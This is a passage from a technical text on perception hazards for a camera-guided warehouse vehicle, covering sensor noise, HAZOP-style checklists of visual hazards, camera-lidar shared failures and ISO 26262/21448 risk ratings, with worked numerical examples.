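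The check on neighbouring pixels works only on raw data. Most cameras calculate full colour by combining neighbouring pixels, and many then smooth or sharpen the result. EMVA excludes such images from its linear model because the processing spreads one pixel's random error to its neighbours. Ordinary noise in a finished colour image can therefore appear as small blotches that look like texture in the scene.

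Comparing two cameras helps locate a problem but doesn't always identify it. If both lose contrast at 25 metres, the cause is probably between them and the worker. If only one does, an engineer would inspect its lens first. However, both cameras would also lose contrast if they were behind the same dirty window or had the same unsuitable exposure setting.

### Setting a threshold from a calm run

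Noise alone occasionally produces a strange reading, so engineers need to know how large a change must be to count as an event. They can find this out from a calm calibration run, as Ravie and colleagues do for their adversity indicator. The spread of the readings in such a run is called the noise floor, and it includes small errors from the robot's motors as well as its sensors.

A simple rule is to set the threshold k standard deviations away from the calm average, with k chosen as a compromise between false alarms and missed detections. For the lowest contrast that counts as visible above noise, Chen and colleagues adopted the factor of three that chemists use as a detection limit, and their fog-chamber measurements agreed with it. Three is low for an alarm that runs all day. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, about one in 740 will exceed the average by three standard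 deviations by chance, which at ten images a second means 49 false alarms an hour. With k = 5, there would be one roughly every four days.

In the warehouse, engineers could fix a test card, half bright and half dark, to a wall and check it from a vehicle parked 25 metres away. If the halves give 10,000 and 7,000 electrons in clear air, the difference is 3,000 and its noise is about 130. With k = 5, the alarm goes off when the difference drops below 2,350. The steam in the earlier example, which reduces the difference to 670, would trigger it at once. So would a much thinner haze with a visibility of about 300 metres.

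That thin haze might have no effect on the detector. The result also depends on what the calm run contained. If the lens was already dusty, the dust becomes part of the baseline and will not trigger the alarm. If the engineers recorded the run on a cool morning, the threshold may be too tight for a hot afternoon, when the sensor is noisier.

### Cases that fall between the two

Some engineers count sensor noise as an adversarial condition. Schnitzer and colleagues list it as one for their driverless train, separately from dust and droplets on the lens. This is reasonable for a test plan, because the detector has to work under all these conditions. It is less useful for finding hazards, because noise within the datasheet's limits is present on every journey without any event causing it.

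Darkness is harder to classify because it is a condition of the scene but degrades the image through noise. Gilroy, O'Dwyer and Bortoleto (2020), in *Characterisation of CMOS Image Sensor Performance in Low Light Automotive Applications*, warn that noise can become the dominant factor in a car camera's image at low light. Suppose most of the warehouse lamps fail and the jacket pixel now collects 25 electrons instead of 10,000, while the wall pixel collects 17.5. The jacket is still brighter than the wall by the same proportion, so the contrast is unchanged. But with read noise of five electrons and one electron of dark current per exposure, the noise in the difference is almost ten electrons. The difference is only 7.5 electrons, so the camera can't reliably distinguish the worker from the wall.

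Averaging 16 images would raise that difference to about three times the noise. An engineer who relied on the averaging check alone would blame the camera, although the lamps had failed. A better record would list the cause (the lamps went out) separately from the mechanism (the image became too noisy to use). If problems are classified by where they first arise, this one belongs to the scene.

Heat can raise the noise without changing the scene. An earlier EMVA release described dark current as doubling with each fixed rise in temperature, but Release 4.0 drops that formula because many modern sensors don't follow it. For a sensor that does, with a doubling every 8 °C, a rise of 40 °C multiplies the dark current by 32, for example from one electron per exposure to 32. Under normal lighting this hardly affects the warehouse camera, since the noise in the difference between jacket and wall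 rises from about 130 electrons to 131. In the dark aisle it rises from about ten to more than twelve.

Heat is an adversarial condition only if it pushes the camera beyond the limits its designers built or tested it for. An unusually hot hall can do this. On an ordinary summer day, the sensor is warmer and its images are noisier than in winter, but the camera is still within those limits.

Dirt on the lens is much more like fog than like sensor noise. Treibitz and Schechner use the same equation for fog and a dirty window. The dirt blocks some of the light, which lowers T, and scatters other light into the image, which raises a. Unlike fog, the dirt stays in the same part of the image when the vehicle moves, and its effect does not grow with the distance to the worker. Dirt alters the light before the sensor measures it, so it would degrade the image even if the camera had no electronic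 noise.

Motion blur needs both a moving scene and a long exposure. A worker who crosses the aisle at 1.6 metres per second moves 3.2 centimetres in an exposure of 20 milliseconds. If the lens has a focal length of 4 millimetres and the pixels are 4 micrometres apart, at a distance of four metres that movement covers

0.032 × 0.004 / (4 × 0.000004) = 8 pixels

An exposure of 2 milliseconds would reduce the smear to less than one pixel, but it would also collect only a tenth of the light. The jacket pixel would then receive 1,000 electrons, and its shot noise would rise from 1 percent to about 3 percent of the signal. A camera designer can therefore reduce blur by accepting more noise, and in a dim aisle may have to accept some of both. Unlike shot noise, which is random, blur follows the direction of movement, and averaging several images of a walking person smears her further.

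Too much light can also be deceptive. A pixel can hold only a limited charge, and once its reading reaches the maximum, more light doesn't change it. Low sun through the loading door may push a whole patch of the image to that maximum. The patch then hardly varies between images, so a monitor that measured only noise would rate it excellent, even with a worker standing in it.

The camera can also work perfectly and still provide too little information. Ravie and colleagues attribute their robot's trouble with featureless bedsheets to sensor degradation, but the camera recorded the sheets correctly. In the equation at the start of this section, the sheets change s but not the sensor or its noise.

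### A benchmark with three kinds of noise

The driving literature often uses "noise" for more than sensor noise. Reliability engineers use "noise factor" just as broadly, for almost anything that makes a product's performance vary. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides natural disturbances into environment noise, sensor noise and object noise. Environment noise comes from the surroundings while the camera records. Sensor noise comes from the sensor's own limitations. Object noise covers the shape, state and viewing angle of the object that the software has to recognise.

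They started with nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 driving sequences of about 20 seconds each, recorded with six cameras that together cover the full circle around the car. Their software added 11 types of disturbance to the validation images, with the strength of each type selected at random from five levels. They named the result nuScenes-N and used it to test FCOS3D and PGD-Det, two detectors that estimate the three-dimensional position of objects from camera images.

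The scores in the table are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections. On the original images, FCOS3D scored 29.8 and PGD-Det scored 31.7. Each pair lists the FCOS3D score first. The averages are calculated from the individual scores.

| Class | Scores by disturbance | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | snow 2.1 / 3.5; rain 17.0 / 18.2; fog 18.0 / 17.5; sunlight 27.3 / 30.7 | 16.1 / 17.5 |
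| Sensor | uniform noise 5.5 / 2.6; Gaussian noise 3.6 / 4.6; impulse noise 6.4 / 5.9 | 5.2 / 4.3 |
| Object | change of scale 6.6 / 6.8; shear 21.6 / 23.6; rotation 13.3 / 12.5; motion blur 9.3 / 8.2 | 12.7 / 12.8 |

All three kinds of sensor noise removed most of the detectors' performance. The effects of environmental conditions varied much more, which an average across those conditions hides. Snow was nearly as damaging as anything in the test, while sunlight lowered FCOS3D's score by less than three points.

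Li and colleagues describe the five strengths only as running from weak to strong, without relating them to visibility in metres or to the noise of a real camera. An average strength of Gaussian noise may therefore be far worse than anything a working sensor produces, while an average strength of fog may be mild, so the results do not show that sensor noise is more dangerous on the road than fog. The simulated noise also differs from the camera standard's model. It is equally strong across the image, which resembles read noise, whereas shot noise in a real camera depends on how much light each pixel collects.

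The scores also do not measure how often a car would have crashed. Li and colleagues note that a detector's error does not necessarily affect the driving. They tested complete driving systems in a simulator, but with obstacles and aggressive traffic rather than these altered images.

Their treatment of motion blur is inconsistent. They class it as object noise in the list of disturbances and in the results, but in a set of example photographs they present it, along with exposure, as sensor noise. Moving motion blur to the sensor class would change the averages only slightly, to 6.2 and 5.3 for sensor noise and 13.8 and 14.3 for object noise, and the ranking of the classes would stay the same.

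The choice of class matters more to someone who has to fix the problem. The benchmark scores sunlight under environment noise but doesn't score exposure separately. Strong sun is a common cause of overexposed images, so a morning of glare at the warehouse door could be classed as either sensor noise or environment noise. An engineer who classes it as sensor noise will probably look for a camera that can handle a wider range of brightness, while one who classes it as environment noise might put a blind over the door, which would protect every camera in the aisle.

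## Expert analysis: listing what can go wrong between scene and algorithm

The glare at the warehouse door is easy to list because it comes back every sunny morning, but conditions that no camera at the site has recorded yet are harder to foresee. Experts can search for them with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they go through a system part by part and combine each part's properties with short prompts called guide words, such as "more", "no" or "other than". *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to computer vision and produced a checklist of 947 entries.

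### A method from the chemical industry

HAZOP began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company that was building ever larger plants in the early 1960s and having trouble with them. *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (Crawley, 2018) reports that one plant took about three years to reach full capacity, and that ICI abandoned another within six months of starting it up. SCI's *Safety first* (2016) describes the first study, in which three people met three days a week for four months to examine the design of a new phenol plant. ICI tried out the full method in 1968. The first course for outsiders ran in 1974, shortly after the Flixborough chemical plant disaster, and was fully booked.

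A HAZOP team divides the plant into sections, lists the parameters of each one, such as flow, temperature and pressure, and applies the guide words to each parameter. For a pipe that carries cooling water to a reactor, "no" combined with "flow" means that the reactor gets no cooling. The team asks what could cause this (a closed valve, a failed pump), what would follow, and what protection exists. "Reverse" combined with "flow" means that liquid runs back up the pipe, which an engineer might not otherwise have considered. The team records the deviations in a table with their causes, consequences and remedies, normally without measured probabilities.

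The quality of that table depends on the team that produces it. Crawley warns that a team can become mentally fatigued in less than five minutes, and says the leader should then stop the session. He also criticises teams that applied every guide word to every parameter, including meaningless combinations, and recommends choosing the realistic combinations beforehand.

Even a careful team can miss a hazard. Crawley describes a water tank on an offshore platform that collapsed because water had collected in a sloping vent line and sealed it. Investigators found the cause by applying guide words to the drawings after the accident, but he thinks a HAZOP beforehand would probably have missed it.

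### Why Zendel and colleagues chose HAZOP

Safety engineers have two other common methods. In failure mode and effects analysis, they list the components of a system and ask how each can fail. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work back through combinations of causes. For example, a car hits the one in front if it is going too fast and does not brake enough.

Zendel and colleagues preferred HAZOP because it works for systems that analysts know little about at the start, and because its guide words prompt ideas. The other methods also suit vision systems poorly. If a worker in a grey jacket stands in front of a grey wall, no component has failed, so a list of failure modes has no obvious place for this situation. A fault tree for "vehicle hits worker" could include a branch for poor images, but somebody would still have to think of everything that makes an image poor.

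### Following the light

Zendel and colleagues used HAZOP to trace information through a vision system, much as a chemical HAZOP traces material through pipes. In their model, information travels from the scene to the camera as light and then through the computer as data. They define a hazard as any circumstance or relation that causes a loss of information. They use the term "visual hazards" for elements and relations that are difficult for vision algorithms, and compare them to optical illusions for people.

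Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, and bounces off one or more objects before entering the camera. The team split this path into seven locations: light sources, the medium, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics and moving parts, its electronics, and the algorithm. They assigned each problem to the location where it first arises, so the failed warehouse lamps would be listed under light sources.

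The locations have 52 parameters in all. Those of the medium are its transparency, colour spectrum and texture, the wave properties of the light in it, and the particles it contains. The team varied the parameters using the seven standard guide words, illustrated here with the team's own examples.

| Guide word | Example |
|---|---|
| No | A surface reflects no light at all |
| More | The light has a higher average frequency than expected |
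| Less | The medium is thinner than expected |
| As well as | Two lamps shine on the same object |
| Part of | Another object hides part of an object |
| Reverse | A light source casts a shadow instead of giving light |
| Other than | A light source emits a different pattern of light |

The team added ten guide words for vision. Five concern space, such as "where else" for light from an unexpected direction and "spatial periodic" for regular patterns. The other five concern time, such as "faster / slower" for an object moving at an unexpected speed.

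Applying 17 guide words to each of 52 parameters gives 884 combinations. At least three co-authors covered each location, with help from specialists at Siemens and elsewhere. Each contributor tried to find at least one meaning for every combination and worked out its consequences, then they compared and discussed their answers. The work took a year. Some combinations had no sensible meaning, such as "close" applied to the camera's electronics, but others had several, so the list has more entries than there are combinations.

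Crawley criticises the use of this exhaustive procedure in chemical plants. It is easier to defend here because the team wanted a list that engineers could reuse for many vision tasks. They also report that awkward combinations led them to ideas they would probably have missed otherwise.

### Two entries worked through

The first example combines the location "light source", the parameter "intensity" and the guide word "more". The experts wrote down a meaning (the source shines more strongly than expected), a consequence (too much light in the scene) and a hazard (overexposure of the lit objects).

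In the warehouse, the jacket pixel collects 10,000 electrons and the wall pixel 7,000. Suppose a pixel can hold at most 12,000. If someone fits lamps that are a fifth brighter, the counts rise to 12,000 and 8,400, and the jacket still stands out. If the lamps are twice as bright, the counts should be 20,000 and 14,000, but both pixels stop at 12,000, so the difference between the worker and the wall is zero. The entry is a prompt to look for such a limit and doesn't give its value.

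The second example applies one of the new guide words, "spatial periodic", to the "positions" of "groups of objects". This means that objects stand at regular intervals, so the same kind of object appears in a regular pattern in the image. The hazard is that the software confuses one object with another.

This matters most in stereo vision, where software compares the images from two cameras mounted side by side. A point in the scene appears shifted between the two images, and the shift grows as the point gets closer:

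d = f·b / z

Here d is the disparity, or shift in pixels; f is the focal length in pixels; b is the distance between the cameras; and z is the distance to the point. The warehouse camera's 4-millimetre lens and 4-micrometre pixels give f = 1,000. With the cameras 0.2 metres apart, a fence four metres away has a disparity of 50 pixels.

Suppose the fence has identical vertical bars ten centimetres apart, which at that distance are 25 pixels apart in the image. If the software matches a bar in the left image with its neighbour in the right one, it calculates a disparity of 75 or 25 pixels instead of 50. The fence appears to be 2.7 or 8 metres away. In the first case, the vehicle brakes too early. In the second, a vehicle that should start braking at seven metres continues at full speed even though the fence is only four metres away.

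Other entries, from the 2015 list and a later version for stereo vision, include several conditions that engineers usually discuss separately.

| Location | Parameter | Guide word | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | beam | less | A narrow beam lights half an object and leaves much of it too dark |
| Medium | transparency | less | Fog or haze reduces visibility with distance |
| Object | reflectance | no | A very dark object has no visible texture or shading |
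| Groups of objects | reflectance | close | A mirror is nearer than expected, and the software takes the reflected scene for a real one |
| Optics | aperture | where else | Reflections inside the lens create a ghost image that looks like an object |
| Electronics | exposure | less | A short exposure collects too little light to match details |

### From 947 entries to 289

The checklist covers any vision task, so users have to narrow it to their own. Zendel and colleagues did this for stereo vision with greyscale images, perfectly synchronised cameras and no use of earlier images. The system had to work indoors and on roads, including in snow, fog and rain.

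Six vision experts, some of them new to the list, went through all 947 entries. They rejected 552 as not applicable and could not decide on 106, because the images alone did not provide enough information. They judged the remaining 289 relevant, then searched three public test sets for at least one example of each.

| Test set | Image pairs | Relevant entries found | Share of 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
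| Middlebury 2006 (indoor scenes) | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 (indoor scenes) | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Even if no entry appeared in more than one set, the three together would contain only 167 of the 289 relevant entries, so at least 122 were missing from all of them. Most of the entries that the experts found in the sets involved overexposure, underexposure, blank surfaces or hidden objects. The sets lacked many effects of the medium, of the sensor and of several light sources acting together. A stereo program could score well on all three sets without being tested on many of the conditions in its specification.

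KITTI contained the most entries, partly because it is the largest set and partly because it was recorded from a car in ordinary streets. Some entries, such as motion blur and reflections on the windscreen, came from poor recording.

### Errors at the marked places

To find out whether the listed conditions cause errors, the experts drew 236 rough outlines around the examples they had found. The team then ran six stereo algorithms on the images. They counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was off by more than two pixels or if the algorithm gave no value for it.

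A high error rate inside the outlines could have an innocent explanation, such as the small size of the areas. Zendel and colleagues therefore compared four selections of pixels:

- the outlined area itself
- a box of the same size with the same centre
- a box of the same size in a random position
- the whole image, apart from a strip on the left

All six algorithms had a higher error rate in the outlined areas than in the whole image on all three test sets. The ratio of the two rates ranged from 1.05 to 2.23 and averaged about 1.6 on Middlebury 2006, 1.7 on Middlebury 2014 and 1.5 on KITTI. At a ratio of 1.6, an algorithm that gets 10 percent of all pixels wrong gets 16 percent wrong in the outlined areas.

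Randomly placed boxes had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the area does not explain the difference. Boxes centred on the marked places had error rates close to those of the outlines, though usually somewhat lower. The errors therefore depend on the location the experts picked.

Zendel's doctoral dissertation, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023), includes an extended version of the experiment with 100 random boxes for each marking and a significance test. Across all six algorithms combined, the marked areas were significantly harder than random ones. The results for one algorithm followed the same trend but never reached significance.

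### Weaknesses of the comparison

The experts chose the places to mark, and a stereo vision specialist knows without a checklist that blank walls and glare cause trouble. The experiment confirms that these specialists can recognise difficult places, but it does not measure how much the guide words helped, because no second group marked the same images without the list. It also leaves out every entry for which the experts found no example, although a systematic method should be most useful for unfamiliar entries.

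Another problem affects KITTI, whose makers measured the true distances with a laser scanner. Reflections, glass and very dark materials disturb the laser as well as the camera. True distances were available for 45.7 percent of the pixels in the whole images but only 37.4 percent of those in the outlines. On the Middlebury sets, which rely on projected light patterns, both figures were above 90 percent. If the laser failed at the hardest places, the KITTI ratios understate the effect, but nobody can check this without the missing distances. The highest and lowest ratios in the experiment both came from KITTI, and the team calls those results erratic.

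The algorithms are also old. All six match small patches of the two images using hand-written rules, while current neural networks can use the wider scene to estimate the distance of a blank wall. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017) repeated the exercise with a different set of algorithms, one of which used a neural network to compare patches. For every algorithm, images with a listed hazard were again more common among the difficult ones. This extends the result a little, but the analysts were told to pick the strongest example of each hazard, which favours difficult images. Neither experiment shows which entries still matter for a network trained in 2026.

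### A narrower list and new tests

The 2017 team also found the checklist's general wording so ambiguous that analysts read the same entry in considerably different ways. To fix this, the team rewrote the list for one task, with an agreed description of what an image must contain, before anyone searched for examples.

They left out most entries about time and began with about 750. They quickly discarded those outside the scope of stereo vision and discussed the remaining 350. Merging duplicates and dropping extreme cases left 117. The 2015 experts had kept 289 for nearly the same task. A claim that a test set covers 70 percent of the hazards therefore means little unless the list and its wording are fixed.

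In a larger group of test sets, the analysts found 48 of the 117 entries. Another 50 appeared in none of the sets. The analysts probably disputed or could not evaluate the other 19.

Zendel and colleagues published 32 of the missing situations as suggestions for new tests and divided them into two groups. In border cases, the software should still give a useful answer, for example when both lenses are dirty in different places. In negative cases, it should report that it cannot give one, for example when a cloud of pollen or leaves hides the whole scene or when one of the two lenses has dried mud on it.

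The warehouse vehicle can stop if its software reports a failure, so such reports are valuable. Ordinary test scores give no credit for them. Zendel explains in the dissertation that a guess on a difficult image can only raise the score, so developers have no reason to make their software report failure.

The list later became a guide for collecting images. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger wanted developers to select the right 100 kilometres of driving instead of covering a million. *Testing robustness of Computer Vision* (Murschitz, 2018) traces the move from stereo vision to WildDash, a public test set of road scenes from around the world. Software tested on WildDash must assign each pixel to a category such as road or person. The organisers know which hazards each image contains, so they can calculate how much each hazard lowers a program's score. WildDash also includes negative cases.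 By 2023, the published checklist had 1,470 entries.

### Lost information that harms nobody

Zendel's dissertation states that its visual hazards mostly reduce the quality of sensor data, unlike classical hazards, which can injure or kill.

Glare from plastic film on the warehouse's top shelf would count as one, although nothing up there is in the vehicle's path.

The experiments give all wrong pixels the same weight, whether they show a wall or a worker. The size of an error in pixels is also a poor measure of danger. At four metres, a disparity that is two pixels too small makes the fence appear 17 centimetres too far away. At 25 metres, the same error makes it appear more than eight metres too far away, although the vehicle has more time to correct the mistake at that distance.

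The 2017 team suggested that a hazard should affect about 1/64 of an image to count as an example, but smaller areas can matter most. In an image of 1,280 by 960 pixels, 1/64 is 19,200 pixels. A worker 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide covers about 17,300 pixels when seen from seven metres away, the distance at which the vehicle needs to start braking. A condition that hid only this worker would fall below the suggested size.

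The checklist is therefore a source of candidates for a separate risk assessment.

### Conditions that defeat both camera and lidar

Designers often add a lidar, which measures distance by timing the reflection of a laser pulse, hoping it will work when the camera does not. But both sensors depend on light, so some conditions can impair both. In *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, Zendel, Huemer and colleagues (2023) extended the HAZOP to find these conditions.

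The lidar version of the analysis keeps most of the camera model but separates the lidar's own laser from other light sources. It also adds two parameters for how a lidar combines single measurements into a three-dimensional picture. Five experts produced 136 lidar entries, each linked to an existing entry for stereo cameras. A highly transparent object, for example, is invisible to the cameras, while the lidar measures whatever stands behind it. A very dark object has no texture visible to the cameras and returns no signal to the lidar.

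Zendel and colleagues looked for such cases in A2D2, a public collection of driving scenes from Audi. Automatic detectors selected 3,455 of about 41,000 camera images for probable overexposure, underexposure or particles such as spray. People then examined the lidar data for each selected image.

| Problem in the camera image | Images selected | False alarm by the detector | Lidar unaffected | Slight lidar damage | Strong lidar damage |
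|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 2,691 | 1 | 2,462 | 224 | 4 |
| Particles | 639 | 16 | 197 | 245 | 181 |
| Underexposure | 125 | 31 | 42 | 38 | 14 |

Particles were by far the worst shared problem and damaged the lidar data in two-thirds of the selected images. Many of these images showed cars throwing up water on wet motorways, which left gaps in the data where the road and other vehicles should have been. Overexposure rarely affected the lidar. In a large share of the overexposed images, only the sky was too bright, and a car doesn't need to see detail there.

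The counts do not show how strongly the two sensors' failures are linked, because nobody examined the lidar data for images without a camera problem. Underexposure is also probably under-represented, since A2D2 contains only well-lit daytime scenes.

In a dark laboratory, the team placed objects about 2.5 metres from a low-cost automotive lidar. For a round glass jug, 99 percent of the measured points were off its surface, by 1.7 metres on average, because many came from the wall behind it. An empty acrylic stand gave similar results, but the lidar measured it correctly once the team put a sheet of paper inside. A matt black paint caused an error of only 2.2 centimetres, which exceeded the sensor's specification but would hardly matter to a vehicle.

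In the test with infrared lamps, gaps appeared only when the lamps pointed straight at the lidar. Shining them on a test surface had no noticeable effect, even though they delivered more than four times the laser's power at its wavelength. Expert analysis had identified a real problem, but it took an experiment to show that the problem occurs under narrower conditions than a simple reading of the list suggests. These results apply to one sensor model, and another lidar may behave differently.

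A second sensor adds less protection when the same conditions cause both sensors to fail. In a hypothetical example, a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 100. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same obstacle once in 10,000. If a tenth of the camera's misses involve glass that the lidar also fails to detect, the figure rises to about 11 in 10,000. Such shared failures are why the team warns that adding lidar cannot completely solve the problems of a camera system. An ultrasonic sensor, which does not use light, would be a better backup for detecting a glass partition.

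### Looking inside the learning process

The light model works well for finding reasons why an image contains too little information, but less well for finding gaps in the training data, such as the shortage of images of crouching people. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) covers this kind of cause by applying HAZOP at three levels: the whole machine, the process of developing its machine-learning software, and the inside of the trained model.

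Their example is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera to find a dock. At the machine level, they combine "no" with the flow of data from the camera to the detector. The hazard is an erratic path, and one remedy is to keep a safe distance whenever the vehicle is uncertain. At the development level, they combine "wrong" with labelling, and the result is low accuracy caused by incorrectly labelled images. Inside the model, an unsuitable setting in one layer can discard part of the image. The team calls problems at the two lower levels latent hazards, because a bad label cannot damage anything until the machine acts on the result.

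They also introduced guide words for machine learning: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and "incapable". They reserve "perturbed" for data that an outside attacker has changed, a much narrower meaning than a departure from design conditions. For the warehouse, engineers applying "incomplete" to data collection would ask which postures, clothes and loads are missing from the training images.

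Qi and colleagues admit that the choice of guide words is rather subjective. They connect problems at different levels partly by looking for the same guide word, so if one expert writes "invalid" and another "wrong" for the same cause, the connection may be missed. They propose a network of probabilities as an alternative, but the values in their example are only illustrative. They did not test whether the layered method finds more hazards than an ordinary HAZOP.

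### A shorter list in current use

Developers who want to test a detector right away may prefer a list that comes with software. The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) alters images to imitate difficult conditions. The mid-2026 version of NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* describes 20 such conditions, including shadows, glare, fog, dirt on the lens, vibration, sensor noise and an unfamiliar viewing angle. Six of the 20 concern the data itself, such as compression errors and an interrupted video feed.

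For each factor, NRTK lists an effect, a root cause and the settings in which it occurs, such as on the ground, at sea or from a drone. Eight factors have a matching function that produces the effect in an image. NRTK lists no function for the other 12, which include glare, shadows and dirt on the lens, although it can also use an outside image library that may cover some of them. A team that tests only what the toolkit can simulate directly would therefore miss the glare from the sun at the loading door.

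NRTK also rates the severity of some factors, with fog, water drops, vibration and air turbulence rated "high" and extreme illumination, sensor noise and poor focus rated "low". It describes the effects as losses of contrast, detail or model performance and doesn't mention injury or damage. A safety engineer who read "severity" in its usual sense, as severity of harm, could conclude that too much light is a minor problem, even in an aisle where it hides a worker from an approaching vehicle.

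## Risk assessment: deciding which perturbations can harm people or equipment

Most perturbations on a long checklist cannot harm people or equipment at a given site. To find those that can, engineers trace each one from the information it removes to a wrong output, then to an unsafe movement, and finally to an injury or a broken machine. They then rate the perturbations that could cause harm by how severe and how likely that harm is.

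### From lost information to a collision

Suppose a cleaner is using a steam hose in the warehouse aisle as the camera-guided vehicle approaches at two metres per second. Like the fog described earlier, the steam hides her until the vehicle is close. Solving the fog equation for distance gives

z = V · ln(c) / ln(0.05)

where z is the distance at which the detector first finds her, V is the visibility in the steam, and c is the share of the clear-air contrast that the detector needs. Suppose c is 0.4. The vehicle travels one metre during the half-second it takes to confirm a detection. If it brakes at one metre per second squared, to keep its load from sliding, it needs another two metres to stop. The detector therefore has to find her at least three metres away.

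| Visibility in the steam | Detector finds her at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 92 m | The vehicle has ample room to stop |
| 10 m | 3.1 m | It stops just in front of her |
| 5 m | 1.5 m | It hits her at about 1.7 metres per second |

Haze with a visibility of 300 metres was enough to trigger the contrast alarm described earlier, but it is harmless here. The analysts can drop it from the list and keep dense steam, with a limit near 10 metres. The contrast and braking values are invented, so a team would have to measure both on its own vehicle. A real detector also becomes less reliable gradually instead of failing at one fixed contrast.

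A missed detection does not always lead to an unsafe movement. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which evaluates a lidar detector separately under different triggering conditions, presents its results as describing the detector, not the danger of a scene. Tracking, sensor fusion, and motion planning come between a detector error and hazardous behaviour. Tracking software might keep track of the cleaner for a second after the steam hides her, but that would not help if the steam lasted for 20 minutes.

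Average error is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose one disturbance always pushes the vehicle half a metre off its path, while another pushes it 0.1 metres off in nine runs in ten and 4.1 metres off in the other. Both average half a metre, but in an aisle with one metre of clearance only the second causes a collision. *When and How Severely* (2026) makes this argument for driving software under added sensor noise, and sorts the resulting errors into six bands instead of relying on the average. It also found that a single noise limit for all six driving scenarios was stricter than necessary in four of them. A hazard list with one entry for "sensor noise" is therefore too coarse.

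### Severity, exposure and controllability

The best-known rating scheme comes from ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), usually called ISO 26262. It covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a road vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. Engineers combine each malfunction with a driving situation and rate the combination in three ways. Severity is how badly the event could injure people. Exposure is how often the situation arises, regardless of how often the part fails. Controllability is how easily the driver or people nearby could avoid the harm.

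Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* gives the names of the lowest and highest classes.

| Rating | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0: no injuries | S3: fatal injuries, or life-threatening ones with uncertain survival |
| Exposure | E0: incredible | E4: high probability |
| Controllability | C0: controllable in general | C3: difficult to control or uncontrollable |

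The three classes determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how strict the development requirements are, from A (least strict) to D (strictest). Engineers look up the level in a grid, reproduced in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, but adding the three class numbers gives the same answer. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. A total of 6 or less means QM (quality management), and no ASIL is assigned. If any class is zero, the scheme does not apply to the event.

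Because the scheme works like a sum, low exposure can offset high severity. Van Eikema Hommes (2016), in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems*, gives the example of a car that leaves a motorway on a tight curve with its adaptive cruise control on. The radar may lose the vehicle ahead, and the car may hit it. This scenario rates S3 for severity and E2 for exposure. If engineers assume that drivers can easily cope and choose C1 for controllability, the total is 6, so a potentially fatal crash gets a QM rating. Van Eikema Hommes doubts that anyone has shown that drivers cope so well. The final rating could still be higher, because the standard uses the worst result from all driving situations.

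Controllability also depends on how much of the driving the machine does. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment Of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, note that the same hazard can have different ASILs at different levels of automation. The warehouse vehicle has no driver, so only the people around it can avoid a collision.

The 2018 edition is due for replacement. ISO has circulated a draft of the part on software to its member bodies for comment.

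### Systems that have not broken down

The part of ISO 26262 that contains the rating scheme excludes nominal performance from its scope. A camera that records steam correctly has not malfunctioned, so the steam is instead a triggering condition under ISO 21448.

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides sensor problems between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 by root cause. A firmware crash and a light detector that has lost sensitivity belong mainly to ISO 26262. Dirt on a radar cover and airborne particles that scatter light belong to ISO 21448. Some problems involve both, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture, which then condenses. A good rating under one standard does not show that a system is safe under the other. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that a perception module with a QM rating can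 still cause a dangerous situation by misidentifying an object, even when the module has no fault.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises the ISO 21448 process. Engineers identify hazardous behaviour and decide how much remaining risk they will accept. They then search for weaknesses in the specification and design, and for the conditions that could trigger them. Based on what they find, they decide whether the design needs to change. Once the system is in use, they monitor it.

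Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020), in *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, worked through the analytical steps for a generic motorway system, using the 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448. That document keeps a hazardous event only if its severity and controllability classes are both above zero, and it does not assign ASILs.

Becker and colleagues combined four hazards, such as drifting out of the lane, with different types of road. The screen removed none of the 20 resulting events, which is unsurprising because almost any loss of control at motorway speed can injure someone. For seven of the events, the team had no crash data to support the severity rating. In the warehouse, the same screen would remove more, including glare from plastic film on the top shelf, which the vehicle cannot reach.

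The team then found 59 triggering conditions that involved technical limitations and 22 that involved foreseeable misuse. Ten concerned the camera, including covered lane markings, a concrete barrier with too little contrast against the road, and black ice, which the camera may not detect. The team also proposed 126 countermeasures.

### A cleaner or a machine in the steam

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in series-production road vehicles, so it does not apply to the warehouse vehicle or the steam. Using its ratings anyway shows how much the risk depends on what the steam hides.

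If the vehicle could crush the cleaner against a rack, the severity is S3. Suppose she uses the hose for 20 minutes of an eight-hour shift, or about 4 percent of the time. If the team defines E3 as 1 to 10 percent, her exposure is E3. She can't see the vehicle through the steam or hear it over the hose, so controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to 9, which corresponds to ASIL C.

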